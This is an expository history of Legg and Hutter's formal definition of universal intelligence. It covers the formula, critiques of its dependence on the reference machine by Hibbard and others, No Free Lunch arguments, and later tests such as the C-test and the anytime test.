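Legg and Hutter's definition still assumes an agent with a fixed boundary and something to aim for. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, objected that this starts too late, because evolution and development first have to produce the agent, its boundary and its goals. They argued that forming or identifying a problem also takes intelligence, and that an agent whose problems come with the environment never has to do this. The objection fairly describes what the measure omits, but it doesn't show that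 the measure is wrong about agents that have already formed. Weinbaum and Veitas presented their own idea as a complement to the usual one and conceded that it can't be stated as clearly.

### From the sentence to the mathematics

The sentence mentions an agent, goals and environments, and the formula needs a precise version of each.

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), Legg and Hutter allowed that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but argued that its intelligence would have no observable consequences. They therefore required the agent to have a goal, which the environment conveys through rewards. This greatly simplifies the measure, because a tester who wants to examine an agent on anything, from noughts and crosses to running a power station, only has to specify an environment. The "goals" and the "wide range of environments" in their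 definition become a single list. Critics later asked whether this choice really leaves the agent's goal open.

**Environments.** Legg and Hutter wanted their definition to cover a wide range of environments. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reworked it. They included all computable environments, which they thought was the largest reasonable set. The widest possible set would contain every rule that assigns probabilities to observations and rewards, but there are more such rules than finite descriptions, so most of them can't be described. No computer could run those rules as a test, and most would have little structure for an agent to learn.

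Some critics found the restriction to computable environments too narrow, because the physical universe might not be computable. Legg and Hutter answered that no known physical law is incomputable in the relevant sense. Quantum computers may solve some problems faster than ordinary ones, but they can't compute anything an ordinary computer couldn't compute with enough time. If physicists discovered an incomputable process, it would probably lead to a new model of computation, and someone could rebuild the definition on that. Even without rebuilding, computable physics would remain an extremely accurate approximation in a huge range of situations, so an agent that did well in computable environments would probably still do well in the universe.

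Because each environment can give a total reward of at most 1, the definition does not require choosing a discount. Legg argued that this favours no attitude to time, because the set of environments includes those that give reward early, late and in between. But the measure gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. A schedule that halves the reward every round takes few bits to describe, while one that gives reward only after some arbitrary late round needs extra bits to specify the round. The measure therefore has an average time preference, which depends on which reward schedules have short programs.

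**Weights.** It's impossible to give infinitely many environments the same positive weight and still get a finite total, so some have to count more than others. Legg and Hutter based the weights on Ockham's razor, the principle that among hypotheses that fit the data one should prefer the simplest. Intelligence tests already use it. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula

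$$2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$$

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. Someone who answers 58 has made no arithmetical mistake, and yet the test marks them wrong for ignoring the simpler pattern.

Legg and Hutter wanted to reward this kind of reasoning even though it sometimes fails. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets the note for "Yes" and loses it for "No". After a dozen rounds any sensible player says "Yes", but the questioner shoots players who say "Yes" in the thirteenth round. Someone not intelligent enough to have spotted the pattern might say "No" and survive by what they called "dumb luck". The measure also includes the same game without the gun. It gives that version far more weight because it needs no extra instructions for the thirteenth round, so an agent that learns to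 say "Yes" scores higher overall.

Legg and Hutter based the weights on complexity because Ockham's razor is about how likely a hypothesis is to be true, and being useful doesn't make a hypothesis more likely. Weighting by difficulty may seem more natural, since psychologists often describe intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity, but Legg and Hutter pointed out that complexity and difficulty can differ. A very complicated environment that always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does, is hard to predict but trivial to succeed in. On this view, a problem is difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. The complicated environment doesn't affect the ranking of agents, because it adds the same amount to every agent's score.

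Legg conceded that weighting by the complexity of the simplest good solution might also have some merit, since something similar works well in certain prediction algorithms. An environment could also be simple by the official measure but hopeless for any real agent, because a very short program may take an enormous time to run. Legg and Hutter noted that people wouldn't usually call such a program simple, and suggested that a practical test should use a measure of complexity that includes running time.

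### The formula

With *E* as the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, the universal intelligence of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

An agent's universal intelligence is the sum, over all environments μ in *E*, of the agent's value, $V_\mu^\pi$, multiplied by the environment's weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The value term represents the "ability to achieve", the sum over *E* represents the "wide range of environments", and the weight represents Ockham's razor. Goals have no separate symbol because they are part of μ.

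The 2006 paper gives a shorter form, $\Upsilon(\pi)=V_\xi^\pi$, where ξ is the universal mixture. Υ is the reward an agent can expect before a lottery assigns it one environment for its whole life, with the weights as the probabilities. The weights add up to less than 1, so the lottery may also pick nothing, in which case the agent gets no reward. Υ therefore always lies between 0 and 1. It is an absolute score, whereas an IQ compares a person with a population. Legg and Hutter thought a relative score would suit machines badly, because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the whole population would change as technology advanced.

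To see how the weights work, suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 2, 3 and 5 bits long. A generalist does well in the two simplest environments and badly in the third, while a specialist performs perfectly in the third and gets no reward in the others.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Generalist's value | Specialist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0 |
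| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.278** | **0.031** |

The generalist's total is 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/32, or about 0.278. The specialist's is 1 × 1/32, or about 0.031. A perfect agent would get about 0.406. Learning to play C perfectly would raise the generalist's total by only 0.028, about the same gain as improving from 0.8 to 0.91 in A.

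### Ranking a few agents

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, since *K* is incomputable, but Legg and Hutter argued that some simple agents can still be clearly ranked. A random agent ranks lowest among agents that aren't trying to fail. It still scores above zero, because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does.

Deep Blue is a larger-scale version of the specialist in the three-environment example. Its value is very high in chess, but chess has a small weight because its rules take many bits to describe, and Deep Blue does badly in everything else.

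They then considered a very simple learner, here called Basic. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the highest average, and otherwise it acts at random. They ranked it above both Deep Blue and the random agent, but didn't rank those two against each other.

In one environment, the agent chooses up or down and earns $2^{-k}$ in round *k* whenever its action differs from the one before. The best policy is to alternate, but Basic can't learn it because its table doesn't include its own previous action. Two-back, a learner that uses the last two actions, observations and rewards, can learn the pattern, so Legg and Hutter ranked it above Basic.

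Another environment is a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$, or climb for a reward of 0 and then collect $2^{-k}$ for sliding down in the next round. Repeatedly climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as always resting. Two-back considers only the next reward, so it rests except for occasional random climbs. An agent that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards climbs, and so ranks higher still.

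Legg and Hutter wrote that it is immediately clear that Basic beats the random agent in almost all environments. The claim is plausible but unproven, and the alternating game is a difficult case for it. Once "down" has earned a reward, Basic's table favours "down", so it mostly repeats that action and earns nothing, while the random agent still switches half the time. The claim that Two-back beats Basic has a similar weakness. A table with more history can represent more patterns but takes longer to fill, so a slow learner can lose to a cruder one where most of the reward comes in the first few rounds. The rankings probably hold on the whole, but they rest mostly on a judgement about which patterns are common in simple environments. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher score.

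AIXI, which has the highest score by definition, gives the scale its upper end.

Legg and Hutter didn't know where humans belong on the scale. In an extremely simple environment, a person should be able to find and exploit the pattern. But much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses, and the environments in the sum consist mostly of bare symbols that don't resemble sights or sounds. They wondered whether people might score no better than some machine learning algorithms, and said that it would take experiments to find out. This is a surprising gap in a definition drawn from descriptions of human intelligence. If people scored below a simple learning program, many readers would take that as evidence against the measure, but Legg and Hutter never said that they would do so themselves.

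### General, unbiased and objective

Legg and Hutter claimed several advantages for the measure. They considered it general because it includes an agent's performance in every well-defined environment, and they thought a broader measure would contradict the Church–Turing thesis, Turing's claim about what his machines can compute. They considered it objective because it needs no judges. The Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a human by typed conversation, depends on who the judges are. In one contest, judges mistook a person for a machine because, as one of them explained, no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

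Legg and Hutter's most ambitious claim is that their measure is unbiased. Designers of human intelligence tests must decide how much weight to give logic, language or visual puzzles, and their culture and theories influence the decision. Universal intelligence instead sets these weights by program length. Every general model of computation proposed had turned out to have the same power, so computation looks like a mathematical fact rather than the product of one culture.

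They added that this had "not entirely removed the problem". Program length depends on the reference machine, so changing the machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. In the three-environment example, suppose that A's program is 5 bits long and C's is 2 bits long on another machine, with B unchanged. The specialist's score rises to 0.25 and the generalist's falls to 0.125. Their order reverses although neither agent has changed and the program lengths for A and C have each changed by only three bits.

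Legg and Hutter seem to have slightly changed their view of how serious the measure's dependence on the reference machine was. In 2006 they listed it as a weakness. They expected the choice between simple machines to have only minor effects for highly intelligent agents, but wrote that the effect could be significant for agents less complex than the reference machine. In the 2007 article, they kept the expectation about intelligent agents and wrote that the order of their simple sample agents was "not particularly sensitive to natural choices of reference machine". They gave no calculation for either statement. They suggested limiting the number of states and symbols that the reference machine may use, and mentioned an attempt by Markus Müller to single out the simplest machines, but acknowledged that nobody had found an elegant solution. Proofs from 2015 made the problem look much worse.

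So only part of the procedure is "objective". Once someone fixes the universal Turing machine, the score follows without further judgement. But fixing the machine is the same kind of choice a test designer makes, except that a test designer's choices are visible in the questions. The 2006 paper makes this choice in half a sentence: "we simply pick one universal Turing machine and fix it."

### Early critics

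When Legg and Hutter presented the work at several conferences, people commonly reacted that it was obviously false or that it was obviously true. Those who thought it false could rarely explain why, and one of the two men chased such a critic out of the conference centre and down the street, begging for an explanation. Those who thought it true saw it as just reinforcement learning with Ockham's razor added. Legg and Hutter agreed that the equation follows fairly easily once one accepts both ingredients, but they saw their contribution as the argument that the result deserves the name "intelligence".

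Some people think a definition of intelligence should tell us how to measure it, and nobody can measure Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter answered that it is better to define the concept cleanly and then work on better tests. They compared intelligence with randomness. Under a standard definition, an infinite sequence of bits is random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians check for a large number of them. If we defined randomness as passing those particular checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

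The comparison with randomness is a good response to the complaint about incomputability, but Υ is weaker in that its ordering of two agents can depend on the reference machine. Whether an infinite sequence is random doesn't, because a fixed number of extra bits makes no difference in the long run.

Legg and Hutter also sketched a possible test. A tester would generate programs at random, use each one as an environment, and weight the agent's scores by program length. The tester could instead go through the programs from shortest to longest, but would then have to reset the agent each time so that it couldn't learn the order. Researchers began to build such tests in the following years.

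In 1995, the AI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Ray Kurzweil, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon also included limits on time or computation in their definitions. On this view, intelligence exists to cope with limited resources, a problem AIXI never faces because it has infinite computing power.

The formula doesn't limit how long an agent can take to act, so one that needs a thousand years per move scores the same as one that makes the same moves instantly. Legg and Hutter argued that adding resource limits to the definition would be "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already has them and the definition needn't mention them. If they aren't, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that the resulting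 machines were intelligent. They made the same complaint about a definition by Warren Smith that admits only problems a computer can solve reasonably fast, arguing that an agent that could sometimes solve harder problems would surely be more intelligent.

They also argued from ordinary usage that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Still, they described the search for algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal of AI. An agent that learns from fewer observations does score higher on Υ, because it loses less reward while learning.

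The rat is a good example against treating efficiency as the whole of intelligence, but it is a weaker answer to someone who thinks the definition should guide research. Wang (2019) started from that view in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed that a good definition should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible, and he again defined intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Υ draws no boundary, since even a random agent scores above zero. Its ideal agent also never has to decide what is worth computing, as a researcher with a real computer constantly does.

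A published reply to Wang, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accepts much of his definition but argues that success at tasks should play a somewhat larger role, as it does when we call animals and human experts intelligent. Both camps agree that resources matter to anyone building a machine, but they disagree about whether the definition of intelligence should include them. The choice probably depends on whether one wants to compare finished agents or design new ones.

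The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle argued that behaviour alone doesn't prove intelligence or understanding. Block described a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. It seems to have no intelligence, however well it converses. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Both arguments apply to any measure that considers only behaviour, and Legg and Hutter accepted that theirs was one.

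A lookup table could score very well on Legg and Hutter's measure. The weights have a finite sum, so a finite number of environments accounts for all but a tiny part of any agent's score. The total reward in each of those environments is also finite, so almost all of it arrives within some fixed number of rounds. If there are finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards, a finite table of AIXI's moves in those rounds could score as close to AIXI as one likes. The table would be absurdly large, and someone would have to know AIXI's moves to write it. A supporter of Block can therefore attribute any intelligence to the writing of the table.

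Legg and Hutter replied that they "simply do not care" whether the agent uses a clever algorithm or a table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. They treated understanding the same way. If understanding affects performance in some well-defined situation, Υ includes that effect, because it covers all such situations. If it has no effect, they weren't sure what the word meant. They gave the same answer about consciousness, emotion and free will, without denying that these exist.

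Whether this is convincing depends on what one means by "intelligence". The table is exactly as powerful as the agent it copies, but the measure can't show whether there is a mind behind the behaviour. Counting only performance also seems slightly inconsistent with the opening of the 2007 article, where Legg and Hutter note that memory and arithmetic no longer seem to test a machine's intelligence and that brute-force search can largely handle chess. If only performance counts, the method shouldn't matter in those cases either. Their best answer is the one they gave for Deep Blue, that the trouble with a chess program is how little else it can do.

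Bruce Edmonds argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no strategy beats any other when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply because their weights aren't equal. They conceded that some more general theorem might limit how high a computable agent can score, though they knew of none. They added that if such a limit existed and humans scored above it, this would prove that humans have an incomputable element, "perhaps consciousness", that helps them perform.

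## 2009–2014: Why some environments must count more than others

Legg and Hutter expected the choice of reference machine to have little effect on the ranking of intelligent agents. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), Bill Hibbard proved that unless that choice is constrained, a single environment can determine almost the whole ranking. He also found that a finite measure that weights all environments equally can give every agent the same score.

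### A machine built around one environment

Hibbard's construction starts from any environment μ and any universal Turing machine, here called the old machine. He defines a new machine that reads programs by three rules:

1. If the program is the single bit 1, run μ.
2. If the program starts with between 1 and *n* zeros followed by a 1, run for ever without producing anything.
3. If the program starts with *n* + 1 zeros, drop them and do what the old machine would do with the rest.

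The new machine is still universal, because rule 3 lets it run every program the old one could. But μ now has a one-bit program and a weight of 1/2, while the shortest program for every other environment has grown by *n* + 1 bits. The old weights added up to at most 1, so the other environments together now weigh at most $2^{-(n+1)}$. For any margin ε, however small, Hibbard can choose *n* so that every agent π satisfies

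$$\tfrac{1}{2}V_\mu^\pi \;\le\; \Upsilon(\pi) \;<\; \tfrac{1}{2}V_\mu^\pi+\varepsilon.$$

With *n* = 10, ε can be 0.001. If two agents' values in μ differ by at least 0.002, the agent with the higher value in μ then ranks higher overall, however the two perform in other environments. If μ is chess, Deep Blue outranks Basic, the simple learner that Legg and Hutter had ranked above it.

The three toy environments show the same effect. Swapping the program lengths of A and C puts the specialist, which succeeds only in C, ahead of the generalist. Applying Hibbard's construction to C, with the original lengths and *n* = 4, gives the specialist a larger lead.

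| Program lengths for A, B, C | Generalist's Υ | Specialist's Υ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 0.278 | 0.031 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 7, 8, 1 | 0.059 | 0.5 |

None of this contradicts the invariance theorem. The new machine can simulate the old one with an interpreter of *n* + 1 zeros, which is only 11 bits when *n* = 10. To simulate the new machine, the old one needs a description of μ and a few more instructions. If μ is simple, both interpreters are shorter than the "hundreds of bits" that Kolmogorov thought reasonable, yet the intelligence measures based on the two machines can still rank nearly every pair of agents differently.

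The choice of reference machine can also give AIXI a low score. Hibbard described an environment that contains a table of the moves AIXI would make in the first *n* rounds. It gives AIXI no reward in those rounds and gives some other agent the full reward. The table is finite, so the environment is computable even though AIXI isn't. Suppose that 99.9% of the available reward comes in those rounds, and that someone builds the reference machine around this environment with ε = 0.001. The other agent then scores at least 0.4995 and AIXI less than 0.0015. AIXI keeps the top score only if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Leike and Hutter later proved stronger results of this kind.

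Nobody would choose such a machine by accident, since its designer has to build μ into it, and Hibbard's theorem doesn't show how far two ordinary machines would disagree. It does show that being universal isn't enough to qualify a machine as a reference machine, yet Legg and Hutter's formula requires nothing else. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* restates the theorem and mentions choosing the machine with the fewest states, along the lines Legg and Hutter had suggested. That would count against a machine with chess built into it, which needs extra states to hold the rules.

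### When every environment counts the same

Weighting all environments equally would avoid favouring any one of them, but this is impossible when there are infinitely many. Hibbard therefore switched to a finite version of the measure, in which the environments are finite state machines. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states, and its current state and the agent's action together determine its next state, the observation and the reward. Hibbard also considered these machines more realistic than Turing machines, citing Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe contains no more than $10^{90}$ bits of information.

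His theorem needs these assumptions:

- There are finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards, and the environments are deterministic.
- All environments with the same number of states have the same weight, and they divide their weight between early and late rewards in the same way.
- No environment is ever in the same state twice, and none stops before the agent's time is up.

If all environments count equally, every agent gets the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, AIXI scores 1/2, and so does an agent that always presses the same button.

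The smallest case has one round and two actions, left and right. Each action gives a reward of 0 or 1, so there are four possible reward tables.

| Left pays | Right pays | Agent that goes left | Agent that goes right | Agent that tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **1/2** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

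A longer game gives the agent a chance to learn, so the proof has to show that learning doesn't help. Hibbard does this by pairing environments. In any environment, changing only the reward for one action in one state produces another environment on the list, with the same weight. An agent behaves identically in both until it takes that action in that state, because until then it has seen exactly the same things. It can do this only once, since the state never recurs. So whatever the agent's history, environments that give a reward of 1 at that point are exactly as common as those that give 0. This holds at every step, so the agent can't learn anything about the next reward from its history.

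The ban on repeated states is essential, because a single repetition lets an agent that learns outscore one that doesn't. Suppose each of the four tables above lasts for two rounds with the same state. An agent that tries left, stays with it if it pays and otherwise switches to right earns 0, 1, 2 and 2 in the four tables. That is 5 over the eight rounds, or 0.625 per round, while an agent that always goes left still averages 0.5.

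Hibbard admitted that the condition may seem artificial, but argued that the physical universe meets it. By the second law of thermodynamics, some irreversible process is presumably always happening somewhere, so the universe as a whole never returns to an earlier state. People still learn, because they treat new situations like similar ones they have met before. This gives no advantage in Hibbard's uniform average, because for every environment in which similar situations bring similar rewards, there are others, equally weighted, in which they don't.

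A measure that treats all environments alike in this sense can't rank agents, so some weighting is unavoidable. Giving equal weights to a smaller, hand-picked set is still a choice of weighting. If we drop the table in which only going right is rewarded, the agent that goes left averages 2/3 and the one that goes right averages 1/3, but only because we dropped that table. Legg and Hutter's answer to the No Free Lunch objection, that their weights aren't equal, is therefore correct, but it raises the question of why those unequal weights are the right ones.

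Unequal weights don't guarantee a ranking either. Suppose the table that rewards both actions and the table that rewards neither have a weight of 40% each, and the other two have 10% each. Every agent still averages 1/2. Agents' averages can differ only if the table that rewards only left and the table that rewards only right have different weights. A theorem by Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint gives the exact condition for optimisation, the problem of finding the highest value of an unknown function. All search methods perform equally well by every standard if and only if any two functions that take the same values equally often, but in different places, have the same probability.

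### How large a difference simplicity makes

Hibbard's own construction proves that simplicity weights can tell agents apart, since it can make any environment in which two agents earn different rewards determine their scores. It doesn't show how much the weights help on a machine that wasn't chosen to produce this result.

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) answered this question for optimisation in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*. A search method probes the points of a finite space one at a time, without repeats, and is scored by the number of probes it needs to find a function's maximum. Each function's probability is proportional to $2^{-K}$, where *K* is the function's complexity given the search space.

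They showed that if functions with shorter programs are more probable, some methods do better than others, provided the space is large enough. Consider functions that are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first point, a short program describes the function, however large the space is. But there aren't enough short programs for every position. In a space of a million points, at least one position needs a program of almost 19 bits. If the function with its 1 at the first point needs only 10 bits, it is more than 400 times as probable as the function that needs almost 19. A method that looks in simple places first therefore has an advantage.

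The required size of the space depends on the reference machine. The proof works for spaces of more than 2,048 points if the simple function takes 10 bits to describe, and more than about $10^{30}$ points if it takes 100 bits.

The advantage is limited by the functions that Everitt and colleagues call needles in a haystack, where a probe that misses gives no hint of where to look next. With *N* equally likely positions, every method needs (*N* + 1)/2 probes on average. Needles are also simple, since a program can specify one with little more than its position, which takes about log₂ *N* bits. So as the space grows, each needle becomes less probable but there are proportionally more of them, and together they keep at least a fixed share of the probability. If this share were 1%, any method would need at least about 5,000 probes on average in a space of a million points. Random search needs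 at most about 500,000, so no method could beat it by more than a factor of 100, and the same limit would apply in a space of a trillion points.

This holds even for incomputable methods, so the best conceivable searcher is only a constant factor better than blind search, though the constant may be enormous. For a computable method with a 100-bit description, the guaranteed minimum number of probes is on the order of $2^{-100}$ times the size of the space, which is less than one for any space that anyone could search. Everitt and colleagues therefore warn against too much pessimism. The theorem rules out a searcher whose advantage grows without limit, but not large differences between real searchers.

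Υ covers far more than optimisation, and simplicity weights help more in many of the other environments. Everitt and colleagues point out that the same prior is optimal in a certain sense for sequence prediction. The needle-in-a-haystack problem is closer to Hutter's password example. Simplicity weights give a good learner a large advantage in environments that reveal their rule, but only a modest one in environments that don't.

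### The weight of the simplest environments

Hibbard also objected that Legg and Hutter's Υ gives more weight to shorter programs when it should favor longer ones. In Solomonoff's theory, it makes sense to prefer short programs because the predictor is looking for programs that fit the data. In Υ, programs are the problems an agent faces, and longer programs generally pose harder problems, which Hibbard thought should count for more. He kept this argument in the 2009 conference version of his paper and noted that the reviewers had discouraged it.

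Hibbard acknowledged that if there are infinitely many environments and their total weight is finite, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero as complexity grows. He also granted that short programs are more probable if coin tosses produce the programs, which is a reason to favour short programs when weighting environments by how likely they are to occur. The disagreement is partly about what the weights are for. Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents for guessing as Ockham's razor recommends, while Hibbard wanted to weight environments as an examiner would, giving more marks for harder questions.

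Hibbard's 2011 paper *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* repeated the objection and added that we don't judge human intelligence this way. An environment with a 30-bit program has a weight of about one in a billion, so an agent that goes from earning nothing to playing perfectly in a million such environments raises its score by 0.00093. It would gain as much by raising its value in one 2-bit environment by 0.0037, say from 0.9 to 0.9037.

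Luck makes this worse. Suppose an environment with a 2-bit program gives half of its total reward for the right move in the first round, before the agent can learn anything. The environment has a weight of 1/4, so a lucky guess adds 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 to the agent's score, as much as perfect play in 134 million environments with 30-bit programs. Hibbard concluded that a less intelligent agent could gain a lead this way that a more intelligent one could never make up in difficult environments.

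The objection is strongest when two capable agents do about equally well in simple environments and we want to know which copes better with hard ones. It is weaker as a claim that complicated environments don't matter, because although no single one does, there are very many of them. For example, if environments with *k*-bit programs had a combined weight of roughly 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), those needing more than 100 bits would account for about 1% of the total. An agent that did better in nearly all of them would gain something, though a single lucky guess could cancel that gain.

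Part of the trouble comes from the timing of rewards. Hibbard noted that if every environment divides its weight over time in the same way, even the best agents earn almost nothing in very complex environments, because most of the reward has gone by the time they have learned enough. He suggested giving different environments different schedules. Legg and Hutter's Υ already allows this, so his objection applies more to his own version of the formula than to theirs.

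### Hibbard's remedies and their costs

In 2008 Hibbard proposed measuring program length in an ordinary programming language instead of on an abstract universal machine. The language would have fixed memory and no recursion, so that every program is a finite state machine, and it would work with numbers, as most scientific programs do. The measure would include only environments whose programs fall between a minimum length, which stops one or two trivial environments from dominating the score, and a maximum length, which makes the number of environments finite. The weights would then no longer have to shrink as programs get longer, and harder environments could even count for more than easier ones.

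Numbers make similarity easier to recognise. An agent that has seen what happens at 20 and 21 degrees can guess what happens at 20.5, but it can't make such a guess about symbols with no order or distance between them. In short programs that mix arithmetic with conditions, a small change in an agent's action usually leads to a small change in reward.

Hibbard acknowledged that this skews the environments towards ones that resemble the physical world, but he saw the bias as an advantage. He argued that our notion of intelligence comes from using our minds in this world, and that a measure's usefulness depends on how its weights abstract from that world. Accepting his remedy means giving up much, if not all, of Legg and Hutter's ambition of an unbiased measure.

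The remedy also depends heavily on what counts as an "ordinary" programming language. A language with a built-in command for chess would be as biased as the machine in Hibbard's proof, and only the judgment of whoever chooses the language rules it out. As Hibbard himself pointed out in 2011 when criticising someone else's proposal, a measure based on a finite set of environments also can't tell agents apart above some level of intelligence.

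His 2011 paper therefore drops the weighted sum. The agent plays a guessing game against an opponent called an evader. In each round both produce a bit, and the agent wins the round if the bits match. The agent beats the evader if, after some round, it never guesses wrong again. Hibbard arranges the evaders in levels according to how much computing time they may use, and an agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it can beat every evader. Beating easy evaders can't make up for losing to harder ones, so the easy ones can't dominate the result. The agent also has unlimited time to learn, and there is always a higher level.

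In a version that uses finite state machines, level *m* consists of the evaders with up to *m* states. Hibbard proved that for every level, some agent can pass it. His agent lists all the evaders at that level, predicts the output of the first one on the list, and crosses off any evader whose output doesn't match what the agent has seen. There are about $10^{26}$ ways to define an evader with ten states, so the proof shows that passing is possible, but the method is hardly practical.

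In exchange, the measure covers only one kind of task, matching bits. It has no counterpart to the environment in Legg and Hutter's slide example, where the agent gives up a small reward now for a larger one later. An agent that fails against one evader at the lowest level also scores zero, even if it beats all the others. The limits on computing time that define the levels are still an arbitrary choice. Hibbard's example uses a fixed number of steps for the first hundred levels and limits that grow in proportion to the round number for the next hundred. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) calls his way of grading these limits "somewhat arbitrary" and surveys alternatives, each of which produces its own measure of intelligence.

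## 2010–2026: Tests built from the definition

Hibbard's proofs concern reference machines designed to produce strange rankings. Whether an ordinary machine ranks agents sensibly is partly an empirical question, and answering it requires a test that real agents can take. Legg and Hutter had suggested generating environments at random and averaging an agent's rewards in them. The researchers who tried this had to change Υ before they could estimate anything, so their results are evidence about measures similar to Υ more than about Υ itself.

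### Letter puzzles with a computed difficulty

The forerunner of these tests, the C-test, is older than the definition. The Spanish computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published it in 1998 as a set of letter puzzles like those in IQ tests. The subject sees the start of a series, such as a, a, z, c, y, e, x, and names the next letter. Here it is g, because the letters alternate between two series, a, z, y, x, which runs backwards through the alphabet, and a, c, e, g, which goes forward in steps of two.

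The C-test differed from an IQ test in that a formula set the difficulty of each puzzle. The difficulty is the lowest total, among all programs that produce the series, of the program's length plus the logarithm of the number of steps it takes. This quantity, called Kt, comes from the mathematician Leonid Levin. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it is computable, because a program that runs for too long can no longer have the lowest total. The series above has a Kt of 12, while a, d, g, j has a Kt of 9.

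A puzzle also needs a single defensible answer. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives a, b, b, c, c as a series the C-test rejects. The rule "write the *n*th letter *n* times" predicts another c, but "write a once and every other letter twice" predicts d, and the two rules are about equally long. The series needs more letters to rule one of them out.

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) reports that people's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on a standard IQ test. But other researchers then showed that fairly simple specialised programs could do reasonably well on some IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this as a sign that the C-test covers only part of intelligence. The C-test also requires only prediction, whereas an agent in one of Legg and Hutter's environments has to explore and plan.

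### What made Υ unusable as a test

Hernández-Orallo and the Australian computer scientist David Dowe set out to build an interactive successor, which they called an anytime test. It was meant to work for any subject, biological or artificial, at any level of intelligence and any speed. An examiner should also be able to stop it at any time and still have a score, which would become more accurate the longer the test ran.

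Υ sums over infinitely many environments, each of which lasts forever, and its weights are incomputable. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argued that a test based on it needs more than a finite sample of environments, a fixed number of rounds in each, and a computable replacement for *K*.

Many environments are of little use for comparing agents, so testing in them wastes time. Some of the shortest programs give the same observation and reward for ever, and in the heaven-and-hell environments nothing the agent does after its first move makes any difference. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore admitted only reward-sensitive environments, in which the agent always has, whatever has happened so far, at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of rounds. A mistake may still be permanent, as long as later choices matter. Draughts fails this condition because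 a player can reach a position in which every move loses, but a small change to the scoring fixes this, such as penalising a loss after 45 moves less than a loss after 25.

Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward is also a problem, because it tends to leave little reward for an agent that spends time learning. Averaging the reward per round doesn't help, because the total is at most 1, so the average goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Without the cap, positive rewards add up for every agent, including a random one, so a high total may only mean that the test was long.

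To solve this, they let rewards run from −1 to 1 and required balanced environments, in which a random agent has an expected reward of exactly 0. In one example, a robot sees a white ball and a black ball in two of three cells and presses one of three buttons. It earns 1 if the white ball is in the matching cell, −1 if the black ball is, and 0 if the cell is empty. There are four equally likely arrangements of the balls. The white ball is in the first cell in two of them and the black ball never is, so a robot that always presses the first button averages ½. Always pressing the second or the third button averages −¼, and pressing at random averages 0. For animals, a negative reward need not be a punishment. An ape could get no fruit for a low reward, one piece for a middling one and two for a high one.

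The rest of their changes concern time. Following Legg and Hutter's advice for practical tests, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replaced *K* with a version of Kt that adds the logarithm of the longest time the environment takes to respond. They also wanted the agent's speed to count, which Legg and Hutter had deliberately left out of the definition. But an agent could then cheat by playing quickly at random until its average happened to be positive and then stopping. To prevent this, the test drops the most recent rewards in proportion to the time an agent has sat idle. If an agent makes ten moves in the first half of the time allowed and then does nothing, only its first five moves count.

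Each of these changes has a good practical reason, but together they produce a different measure. Υ includes the environments that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe excluded, does not account for speed, and has no negative rewards.

### How the anytime test adapts

An examiner who knows nothing about the subject can't tell in advance how hard the environments should be or how long each should last. Psychologists have a similar problem with people of different ability, and some of their computerised tests choose each question according to the previous answers. The anytime test does the same with environments:

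1. It starts at complexity 1 and allows one microsecond per environment.
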